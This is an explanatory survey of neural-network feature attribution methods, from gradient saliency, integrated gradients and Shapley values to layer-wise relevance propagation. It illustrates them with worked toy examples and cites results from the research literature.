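# Gradient saliency, relevance propagation and decomposition methods for explaining neural network predictions

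## What an attribution score is

Feature attribution is a group of techniques for explaining single predictions of a trained neural network. An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a time step, a score meant to express how much that part contributed to the network's output. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the image, often called a saliency map. Some methods differentiate the output with respect to the input, some redistribute the output backward through the layers, and some split every intermediate result into parts during the forward pass.

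These methods all work on a network after training, when its weights are fixed. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define an explanation as the collection of human-readable features that contributed to a decision on a given example. They call this a functional understanding of the network, which covers the parts of the input a prediction depends on but not how the network works internally.

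### Choosing the output to explain

An attribution method takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one score per input feature, $(a_1, \dots, a_d)$. The scores explain a single number, the target output. Most networks produce many numbers, so someone has to choose which one to explain. An image classifier with a thousand classes, for example, computes a thousand raw scores, called logits, before it turns them into probabilities. In classification the choice is rarely hard. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the target is usually the output neuron of the correct class, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) use that class's logit in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

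The logit has a practical advantage over the probability, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, a fall in the logit from 7 to 5 lowers the probability only from about 99.9 to 99.3 per cent, although a good deal of evidence has been lost. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), a study of prediction from clinical records, measures the effect of deleting inputs on the logit for this reason. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead define the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, so "the prediction" can mean different numbers in different papers.

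Choosing which output to explain is harder when the network does something other than classify. A network that forecasts electricity demand for the next 24 hours produces 24 numbers, and last night's peak may matter a great deal to the forecast for 7 p.m. tomorrow but hardly at all to the one for 3 a.m. We could explain either hour, the day's total, or the difference between two hours, and each would give different scores. A translation system chooses each output word based on the source sentence and the words it has already written, so each output word needs its own set of scores, and the partial translation counts as an input.

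Language models pose a further problem because a single next-word logit mixes many decisions together. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Standard scores for "barking" usually put most weight on the word just before it. That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb in -ing, but it is not what most people want to know. The scores pointed to "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative was "walking". In both cases, the target was the difference between the model's outputs for the chosen word and the alternative.

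For many methods the change takes little extra work. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), an input word's contribution to a logit difference is its contribution to one logit minus its contribution to the other, so evidence that favours both words equally cancels out. Finding a sensible alternative is harder. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used logit differences to study mistakes that small open language models made on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer, and they required a logit difference above 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. They found such a pair for 40.7 per cent of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 17.0 per cent on one with long, multi-step tasks. They therefore excluded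 most of these failures before applying any attribution method, though their criterion was deliberately strict and a looser one would have kept more.

### Signs and baselines

A signed score is positive if the input raised the target output and negative if it lowered it. An unsigned score, which comes from taking an absolute value, a square or a vector's length, has only a magnitude. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide negative evidence, and they set aside one of the oldest saliency methods for that reason. Losing the sign matters more when the target is a logit difference, because an unsigned score for "dog" does not show whether the word favoured "barking" or "crying".

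Most contribution scores also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features being scored. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for this from the way people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. For text, they suggest replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent the word) with a vector of zeros.

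The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, for example, the pixels of a black cat match the baseline and so count as absent. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They use all zeros for handwritten digits, since that is the background of the images, and for DNA they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and they want authors to report the baseline along with the map.

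### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

People often call an input "important" without deciding what they mean. They may mean that the output is sensitive to the input, so that a small change in the input would change the output a lot. They may also mean that the input accounts for a large part of the current output, or that removing the input would change the output.

Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from contribution with a forecast of capital ten years ahead, based on two investments:

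$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

An extra dollar in the second investment returns ten dollars, against 1.05 in the first, so the forecast is far more sensitive to $x_2$. Suppose someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The forecast is then 115,000 dollars, and the first investment now ranks higher because it accounts for 105,000 of that, while the second accounts for 10,000. Sensitivity is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but it doesn't measure how much each investment contributed to the total. Montavon and colleagues make the same point about images, where sensitivity scores show what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

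In this example, the effect of removing an input equals its contribution. Without the first investment, the forecast falls by exactly 105,000 dollars. The two are equal in any linear model if removing an input means setting it to its baseline, which may be why they are so easily confused. They differ once inputs interact. For example, the output of $y = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) is 1. Removing either input brings the output to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, twice the output being explained.

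Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that deleting part of an input also damages it. When the output drops, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing evidence or an input unlike anything in the training data. Removing a model's input also differs from intervening in the world. Blanking out the blood pressure in a patient's record leaves every other entry unchanged, while a drug that lowered the pressure would probably change several of them. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attribution scores as the effects of real-world interventions.

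### A small example without an obvious answer

A function of two inputs is enough to make the trouble visible:

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there is a difference of 1 to account for. The function might describe an alarm wired to two smoke detectors, both of which have gone off. Either detector alone would have made the alarm ring at full volume. The question is how much of the 1 to attribute to each detector.

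If the shares must add up to 1, infinitely many pairs qualify. Wang and colleagues observe that this problem is general, because there are as many unknown scores as inputs and only one prediction to constrain them. Sundararajan and colleagues give a reason for choosing one half each, which is that inputs with identical roles and values should receive identical scores. But a score of one half suggests that removing one detector would halve the alarm, when removing it would have no effect. Somebody who thinks a sufficient cause deserves full credit might give each input 1, for a total of 2. Somebody who cares only about what each detector added, given that the other had already gone off, would give each 0. All of these scores are calculated correctly, but they reflect different views of what a score should mean.

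Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input network that saturates in this way, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input version whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Saturation is common in real networks, where any one of several patches of fur may be enough to identify a cat in a picture.

### ReLU layers, LSTMs and transformers

How a method can divide an output among the inputs depends on how the network computes that output. In an ordinary feed-forward network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the whole network behaves like a linear function plus a constant. The alarm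 example is a network of this kind with one hidden unit: $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = 1 - h$. At the baseline, $h$ is 1 and cancels the constant in $y$. At (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the inputs switch the hidden unit off and it no longer cancels the constant. The output of 1 therefore comes entirely from a bias, which belongs to neither input.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory vector, the cell state, from step to step. From the current input and its own previous output, it computes a candidate signal $g_t$ to write into memory and several gates with entries between 0 and 1. In the usual form, a forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, an input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate, and the new cell state is their sum, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1}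 + i_t g_t$, entry by entry. An output gate then scales the memory, squashed to lie between −1 and 1, to produce the output. The multiplications make attribution difficult. If the signal is 0.8 and the input gate is 0.5, the LSTM writes 0.4 into memory. The signal may come from one word and the gate value from an earlier one, and the arithmetic of weighted sums does not determine how to divide the 0.4 between them.

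Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process the positions of a text in parallel. The model turns each token into an embedding, and each position then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it computes non-negative weights that sum to 1 over the positions it may draw on, then takes the weighted sum of their values, which are vectors computed linearly from their normalized residual streams. A feed-forward part works on each position separately. Normalization, usually placed before each part, rescales a vector by a measure of its own size, so the effect of any one contribution depends on everything else in the vector. Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Attention weights are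 unreliable as attribution scores because a position may have a large weight and a value close to zero. The weights also depend on the input, so every product of weight and value raises the same problem as a gate in an LSTM.

### Faithful scores and plausible ones

Attribution scores matter in practice mainly because high accuracy does not show that a network relies on the right evidence. The network may have learned a shortcut, an artifact that happens to go with the correct answer in the data. Montavon and colleagues recommend using explanations to help check a model before use. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists work of this sort on networks that detect COVID-19, as well as scientific uses such as searching for mathematical conjectures and for links between a molecule's structure and its activity. A wrong score can lead a developer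 to approve a model that depends on an artifact, or a chemist to spend months on a group of atoms that the network ignored.

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores match what the network computes. It can conflict with plausibility, which is how well the scores fit what a person expects to see. Wang and colleagues cite a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that model highlights the snow, which looks like a mistake to a person. A map that highlights the animal's face looks right but misrepresents how the model told the animals apart.

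Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favors methods that match the viewer's expectations. In their example, a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which looks like a sensible reason for calling it a zero. Occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, produced a more scattered map. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output more for about the first 20 pixels, and integrated gradients' ranking changed it more after that. The neater map therefore did not identify the pixels that mattered most individually. Sharp maps can mislead even more. Deng and colleagues report a proof by Nie and colleagues that deconvolution and guided backpropagation largely reconstruct the input image and do not reflect how the network reached its decision.

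Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so a map can't be checked against them. When a map looks odd, the network may be using odd evidence or the method may have failed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the two, so they proposed axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have, and asked which methods satisfy them.

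## Scores from gradients and from removing inputs

One of the oldest attribution scores is the derivative of the target output with respect to each input. Training software computes derivatives with respect to the weights by applying the chain rule backward from the output. Continuing this backward pass to the input gives a derivative for every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these derivatives to draw saliency maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They credit David Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers, published in 2010.

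Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates the class score:

$$f(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Their map marks the pixels where a small change would move the score the most. These pixels tend to lie on the object. When the researchers used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4 per cent. The winning entry's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but unlike their entry, it had learned from images with the objects' locations marked.

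The alarm example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, illustrates the saturation problem with gradients. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the output levels off, so a small change to either input doesn't change the output. Both inputs therefore get a gradient score of 0, although they are the only reason the alarm is ringing.

### Gradient×input

Multiplying each derivative by the input's own value turns a sensitivity into an estimate of a contribution:

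$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product of gradient and input in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the input's current value and zero. This is true for the two investments, so each score equals the investment's contribution. Attribution patching applies the same estimate to activations inside a network and still takes one backward pass.

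Saturation remains a problem because an input of 1 times a zero derivative is zero, so the alarm's scores are again (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) use a single ReLU with a bias of −10 to show a second fault. As the input rises past 10, the unit turns on and its output is barely positive, but the input's score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, with −10 going to the bias.

The 2016 paper shows the effect in a network trained to recognize 200-letter DNA sequences containing both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG. In a correctly classified sequence, gradient×input missed GATA, even though both patterns are required. Shrikumar and colleagues also warn that an LSTM gate's derivative is close to zero when the gate is almost fully open or shut, which may be when the gate matters most.

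Biases explain part of the problem. For any input, a ReLU network's output is the sum of the gradient×input scores plus a remainder that comes from the biases. In the alarm example, the remainder is the whole output. It can be large in real networks too. Wang and colleagues report that the remainder alone correctly classified more than 30 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes.

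### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. This may be because the gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly. The gradient is a product of weight matrices, one per layer, with the rows of switched-off units set to zero, so it stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. A deep network has many units that might switch, and each switch can change the derivatives for a large part of the image.

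In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for sudden jumps in the derivatives with respect to a single pixel as they added a tiny amount of noise to an image. The derivatives changed substantially, even though the first and last images looked identical to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The researchers conjecture that these fluctuations cause the speckle in saliency maps, but they allow that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. They did not measure whether the fluctuation grows with network depth.

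Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat a(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* found little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input, and noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well. At 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The evidence for it is visual. The researchers inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, a test that favours maps people like. The method also introduces some noise of its own. Adding noise to a white pixel can make it brighter than white, a value absent from the training data, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to samples like this.

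Averaging over nearby points fixes saturation only if some of those points lie outside the flat part of the function. With noise of standard deviation 0.15 on each detector, only about one noisy copy in a million would bring the alarm's sum below 1, so the average stays practically zero.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by working at a late layer of a convolutional network. Each channel of such a layer is a small grid, called a feature map, that records where in the image the network found a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and average it over the grid's $Z$ cells. This gives one weight per map. They then add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

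$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and its map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM can be used with any differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to image captions and to answers to questions about images. In a test of drawing boxes around objects, with one network and one guess per image, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for plain gradients.

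A box test measures whether the map finds the object, but the network may have used other evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks tested), its final ReLU removes evidence against the class, and its scores do not add up to the output. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen the maps by multiplying them by guided backpropagation maps, but the fine detail then comes from a method that largely reconstructs the image.

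### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. It replaces one input with its baseline, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

For images, researchers usually cover, or occlude, a patch rather than a single pixel, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). In genetics, they mutate one letter of a DNA sequence at a time. Each patch or letter requires a full forward pass, so scoring a 100 by 100 image pixel by pixel takes 10,000 extra runs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps looked much like occlusion maps and took far less computation.

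An occlusion score measures the actual effect of a specific change to the input, which no gradient score does. But it tests only one change at a time, so redundant inputs all look useless. If two smoke detectors are both triggering the same alarm, switching off either one leaves it ringing, so both score 0. Covering larger patches of an image helps if the redundant evidence is close together, but not if it is spread out.

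### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) measures the slope along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input, not just at the end:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the images in between are darker versions of the photograph that brighten as $\alpha$ increases.

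In the alarm example, with both detectors starting from zero, the point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output there is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 as long as $\alpha$ is below one half. After that the output has reached 1 and the derivative is 0. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

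and the same calculation gives one half for $x_2$. The scores (0.5, 0.5) add up to the change in the output. The integral also shows what went wrong with the plain gradient, which is the slope at $\alpha = 1$ alone. All of the increase happened earlier on the path.

In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline equals gradient×input. Scaling the input up or down never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the path from zero to the input. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods are equal for any network whose output scales in proportion to its input.

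In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over $m$ equally spaced points. In the alarm example, five points give scores of 0.4 each, a total of 0.8 instead of 1, while 25 points give 0.48 each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral on most networks, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the change in the output and to add points if the two differ.

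IG maps can also be noisy, partly because of the flat stretch of the path. The output hardly changes there, but individual pixels may still have large derivatives of opposite sign, which cancel in the sum but remain visible in the map. Wang and colleagues describe several fixes. Split IG produces a cleaner map by stopping once the output has made a chosen fraction of its total rise, but the scores then no longer add up to the full rise. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, the alarm's scores become 0.45 each. Guided IG changes the path so that the pixels with the smallest derivatives move first. Wang and colleagues conclude that visible noise still persists.

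Because the scores add up, they can serve as a rough account of the prediction. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of the network's score and all other pairs −3 per cent. In a related network, they noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to discover that the architecture was failing to combine information about atoms and pairs properly.

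### The baseline problem

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in front of the integral gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, however much the network depends on that pixel. Black pixels therefore count as absent under a black baseline. Gradient×input has the same limitation because its implicit baseline is zero.

A different baseline can also change how credit is shared between other inputs. Suppose the first smoke detector normally reads 0.5 because it hangs near a kitchen, so the baseline is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0). The output at this baseline is 0.5, and the path reaches the flat region a third of the way along. IG then gives the kitchen detector one sixth and the other detector one third, whereas the (0, 0) baseline gave them equal credit for the same network and input.

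Possible baselines for images include a blurred copy, random pixels and the image farthest from the input. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution, such as the training data, so the user must choose a distribution instead of a single image. Choosing a baseline is also difficult for tabular data, where zero often has a meaning of its own, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, a blood pressure of zero does not mean that the value is unknown.

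Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that produces an output near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone could change a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and an explanation that started from that image would carry over traces of the microscope. Boundary-based IG, however, deliberately uses an altered image as its baseline, choosing the closest version of the input that the network puts in another class. It therefore explains only what keeps the input on its side of the decision boundary.

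Text has no counterpart to a black image. A zero vector in place of a word's embedding corresponds to no word, and neither do most points between it and a real embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero should represent the least important input. The scores in their translation example look sensible, with the German "und" attributed mostly to "and" and "Morgen" to "morning". But they judged this example by eye, and the tendency for unimportant words to have short vectors may not hold for a particular word or model.

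### Shapley values and SHAP

IG moves all the inputs together, but one could also switch them from baseline to actual value one at a time. Each input's credit is then the change in the output when its turn comes. In the alarm example the first detector to switch gets the whole 1 and the second gets nothing. Shapley values, which come from game theory and the economics of sharing costs, average over every possible order:

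$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(x_{P \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_P)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in a given order, and $x_P$ has those inputs at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. The alarm's inputs have two possible orders, which give scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.5, 0.5). Occlusion measures only what an input adds when it comes last.

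IG and Shapley values agree here but not in general. For $y = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path and so determines the output. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argue that the straight path is the natural choice among single paths because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

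Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images. A 100 by 100 picture has 10,000 factorial orders of pixels, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling a few orders is possible, but the scores then depend on which orders are drawn. Ten random orders might split the alarm's credit 0.7 to 0.3. The scores would still sum to exactly 1, as they do for every single order, so checking the total, which can reveal that IG used too few steps, cannot reveal that too few orders were sampled. Many of the runs also combine some pixels from the input with others from the baseline, producing images unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these distort the scores.

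SHAP, developed by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, is a framework for estimating Shapley values with a manageable amount of computation. For neural networks, one shortcut is DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through the layers in a single pass. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation to SHAP values whose scores still add up to the change in the output. However, an approximation may divide that change among the inputs differently from exact Shapley values.

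### Sounds, volumes and transformer layers

Nothing in these formulas requires the inputs to be pixels. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use wavelets, short wave-like patterns that each have a position and a scale. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a sum of such patterns, and the inverse transform recovers the signal exactly. The researchers differentiate the network's output with respect to the coefficients $z$ of this sum:

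$$a = \left|\frac{\partial f\big(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The extra step only requires the chain rule, so a single backward pass is still enough. The same code works on sound recordings, photographs and three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and it also works with SmoothGrad and IG. For IG with a baseline of zero, the only change is that the method divides the same total among patterns instead of pixels. This is because the transform is linear, so the path runs through the same signals as before.

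Scores for patterns can distinguish an elephant's outline from the texture of its skin at the same spot. Kasmi and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes relied more on coarse patterns than an ordinary classifier did, which agrees with earlier work that used other methods. Their faithfulness results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. On photographs, the wavelet scores did clearly better than the usual methods, both when the researchers restored the highest-ranked features and when they removed them. On sound recordings, the wavelet scores did better in the restoration test but worse than ordinary IG in the removal test. On volumes, the plain gradient did best in the restoration test. The method does not extend to text or to shapes stored as loose points.

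*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derived IG scores for an intermediate layer of a network. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply IG within a single transformer layer, from the token vectors that enter it to those that leave. IG explains a single number, but the layer produces a vector for each token, so they use the distance between that vector and the one the layer would produce from the baseline. With 32 steps per integral, this gives a table of how much each token contributed to every other token's update.

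Suzuki and colleagues also computed IG separately for the attention and feed-forward parts, multiplied the results, and compared the product with IG for the whole layer. In tests on 1,700 sentences, the choice of attention baseline affected the agreement most. Changing the feed-forward baseline between zero and the attention part's own baseline output made almost no difference. The agreement was closest among configurations that used the vector of the token being updated as the baseline for every token. In those configurations, the updated token equals its own baseline and so scores zero, as a black pixel does against a black baseline. Suzuki and colleagues had to estimate that token's share by other means in some configurations. The tests cover one small model, BERT-base, and show that two IG calculations can agree, but not that either matches what the layer does.

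## Relevance propagation in feed-forward networks

Gradient and occlusion methods treat the network as a single function and measure how its output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead goes through the network one layer at a time and divides up the output's value. According to the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a group at the Berlin institute introduced LRP in 2015 with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo.

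LRP starts with a forward pass and keeps the activation of every neuron. It assigns the output neuron a relevance equal to the target output, usually a logit. It then divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this step until it reaches the input. This takes about as long as computing one gradient.

Suppose neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and feeds neuron $k$ through the weight $w_{jk}$. Before its ReLU, neuron $k$ has the value $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $b_k$ is its bias. If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, the basic rule is

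$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

The bias gets the share $b_k/z_k$. A neuron that feeds several others adds up its shares from all of them.

Other common layers need little extra work. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, pass relevance through a ReLU unchanged. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a patch, so that value gets all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights. After training, batch normalization multiplies and shifts activations by fixed amounts, so Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring linear layer before running LRP.

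### A small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 6h_1 + h_2$$

At the input (1, 2), $h_1$ is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and $h_2$ is 3, so the output is 15. LRP starts with this output as the relevance and assigns 12 to $h_1$ and 3 to $h_2$, the amounts they contributed.

We next divide the relevance of 12 at $h_1$ among its inputs and bias. The unit's value of 2 is the sum of 3 from $x_1$, −2 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias. Multiplying each contribution by 12/2 = 6 gives 18 for $x_1$, −12 for $x_2$ and 6 for the bias. The other hidden unit has no bias, and its relevance of 3 splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The total relevance is 19 for $x_1$, −10 for $x_2$ and 6 for the bias.

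These three numbers add up to 15, but the relevance of the two inputs alone adds up to 9. LRP's conservation property is that the relevance in each layer adds up to the target output, which holds exactly only if the biases count as recipients of relevance.

Conservation also does little to determine where the relevance goes, so the content of an LRP explanation comes from the sharing rule. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a map could satisfy conservation by spreading the output evenly over all the pixels or by assigning it all to the first pixel.

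### Rules for noise and negative evidence

The basic rule can produce large scores of opposite sign. In the example, $h_1$ had a relevance of 12, but the absolute values of the shares redistributed from it add up to 36. When this happens repeatedly in a deep network, the positive and negative scores can grow while their sum stays the same, and the map becomes noisy.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_k$:

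$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The $\epsilon$ term mainly affects neurons whose input contributions nearly cancel. If contributions of 100 and −99 leave a sum of 1, setting $\epsilon$ to 1 halves the relevance the neuron passes on. With the same $\epsilon$, a neuron with a sum of 20 loses less than 5 per cent. The lost relevance is not redistributed, so the rule reduces noise but no longer fully conserves relevance. In practice $\epsilon$ is often much smaller, such as the 0.001 used in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

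The gamma rule boosts positive weights, and the positive-weights rule, also called the $z^+$ rule, drops negative ones altogether. Writing $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, the two rules are

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+}\, R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+ + b_k^+}\, R_k$$

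The gamma rule is the same as the basic rule when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the positive-weights rule as $\gamma$ grows. The gamma and positive-weights rules both assume that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. The table applies all four rules to the relevance of 12 at $h_1$, with an unusually large $\epsilon$ to make its effect visible.

| Rule | $x_1$ (contributed 3) | $x_2$ (contributed −2) | Bias (contributed 1) | Lost |
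|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18 | −12 | 6 | 0 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 12 | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 12 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Positive weights | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The epsilon rule shrinks every share by the same factor, so the negative share of $x_2$ stays the same size relative to the positive share of $x_1$. The gamma rule reduces the negative share more than the positive one, and the positive-weights rule removes the negative share entirely.

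Dropping negative evidence can assign relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output. For example, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ always equals $x_1$ when the inputs are nonnegative. At (1, 1), the positive-weights rule ignores the subtracted unit and splits the output evenly between the two inputs. The basic rule gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey warn more generally that some LRP rules give relevance to an input the output does not depend on.

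The alpha-beta rule is another way to control negative evidence. It shares $\alpha R_k$ among the positive contributions and $-\beta R_k$ among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that total relevance stays the same. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the positive-weights rule. Larger values of $\beta$ produce sharper heatmaps, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016).

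### Different rules at different depths

For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the gamma or positive-weights rule in the convolutional layers below. Near the output, few layers remain to amplify noise, and positive and negative evidence are easier to tell apart. Further down, many nonlinear layers lie between a neuron and the output, so it is hard to tell whether a single pixel counted for or against the prediction. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over neighbouring pixels instead of giving each one an unreliable sign.

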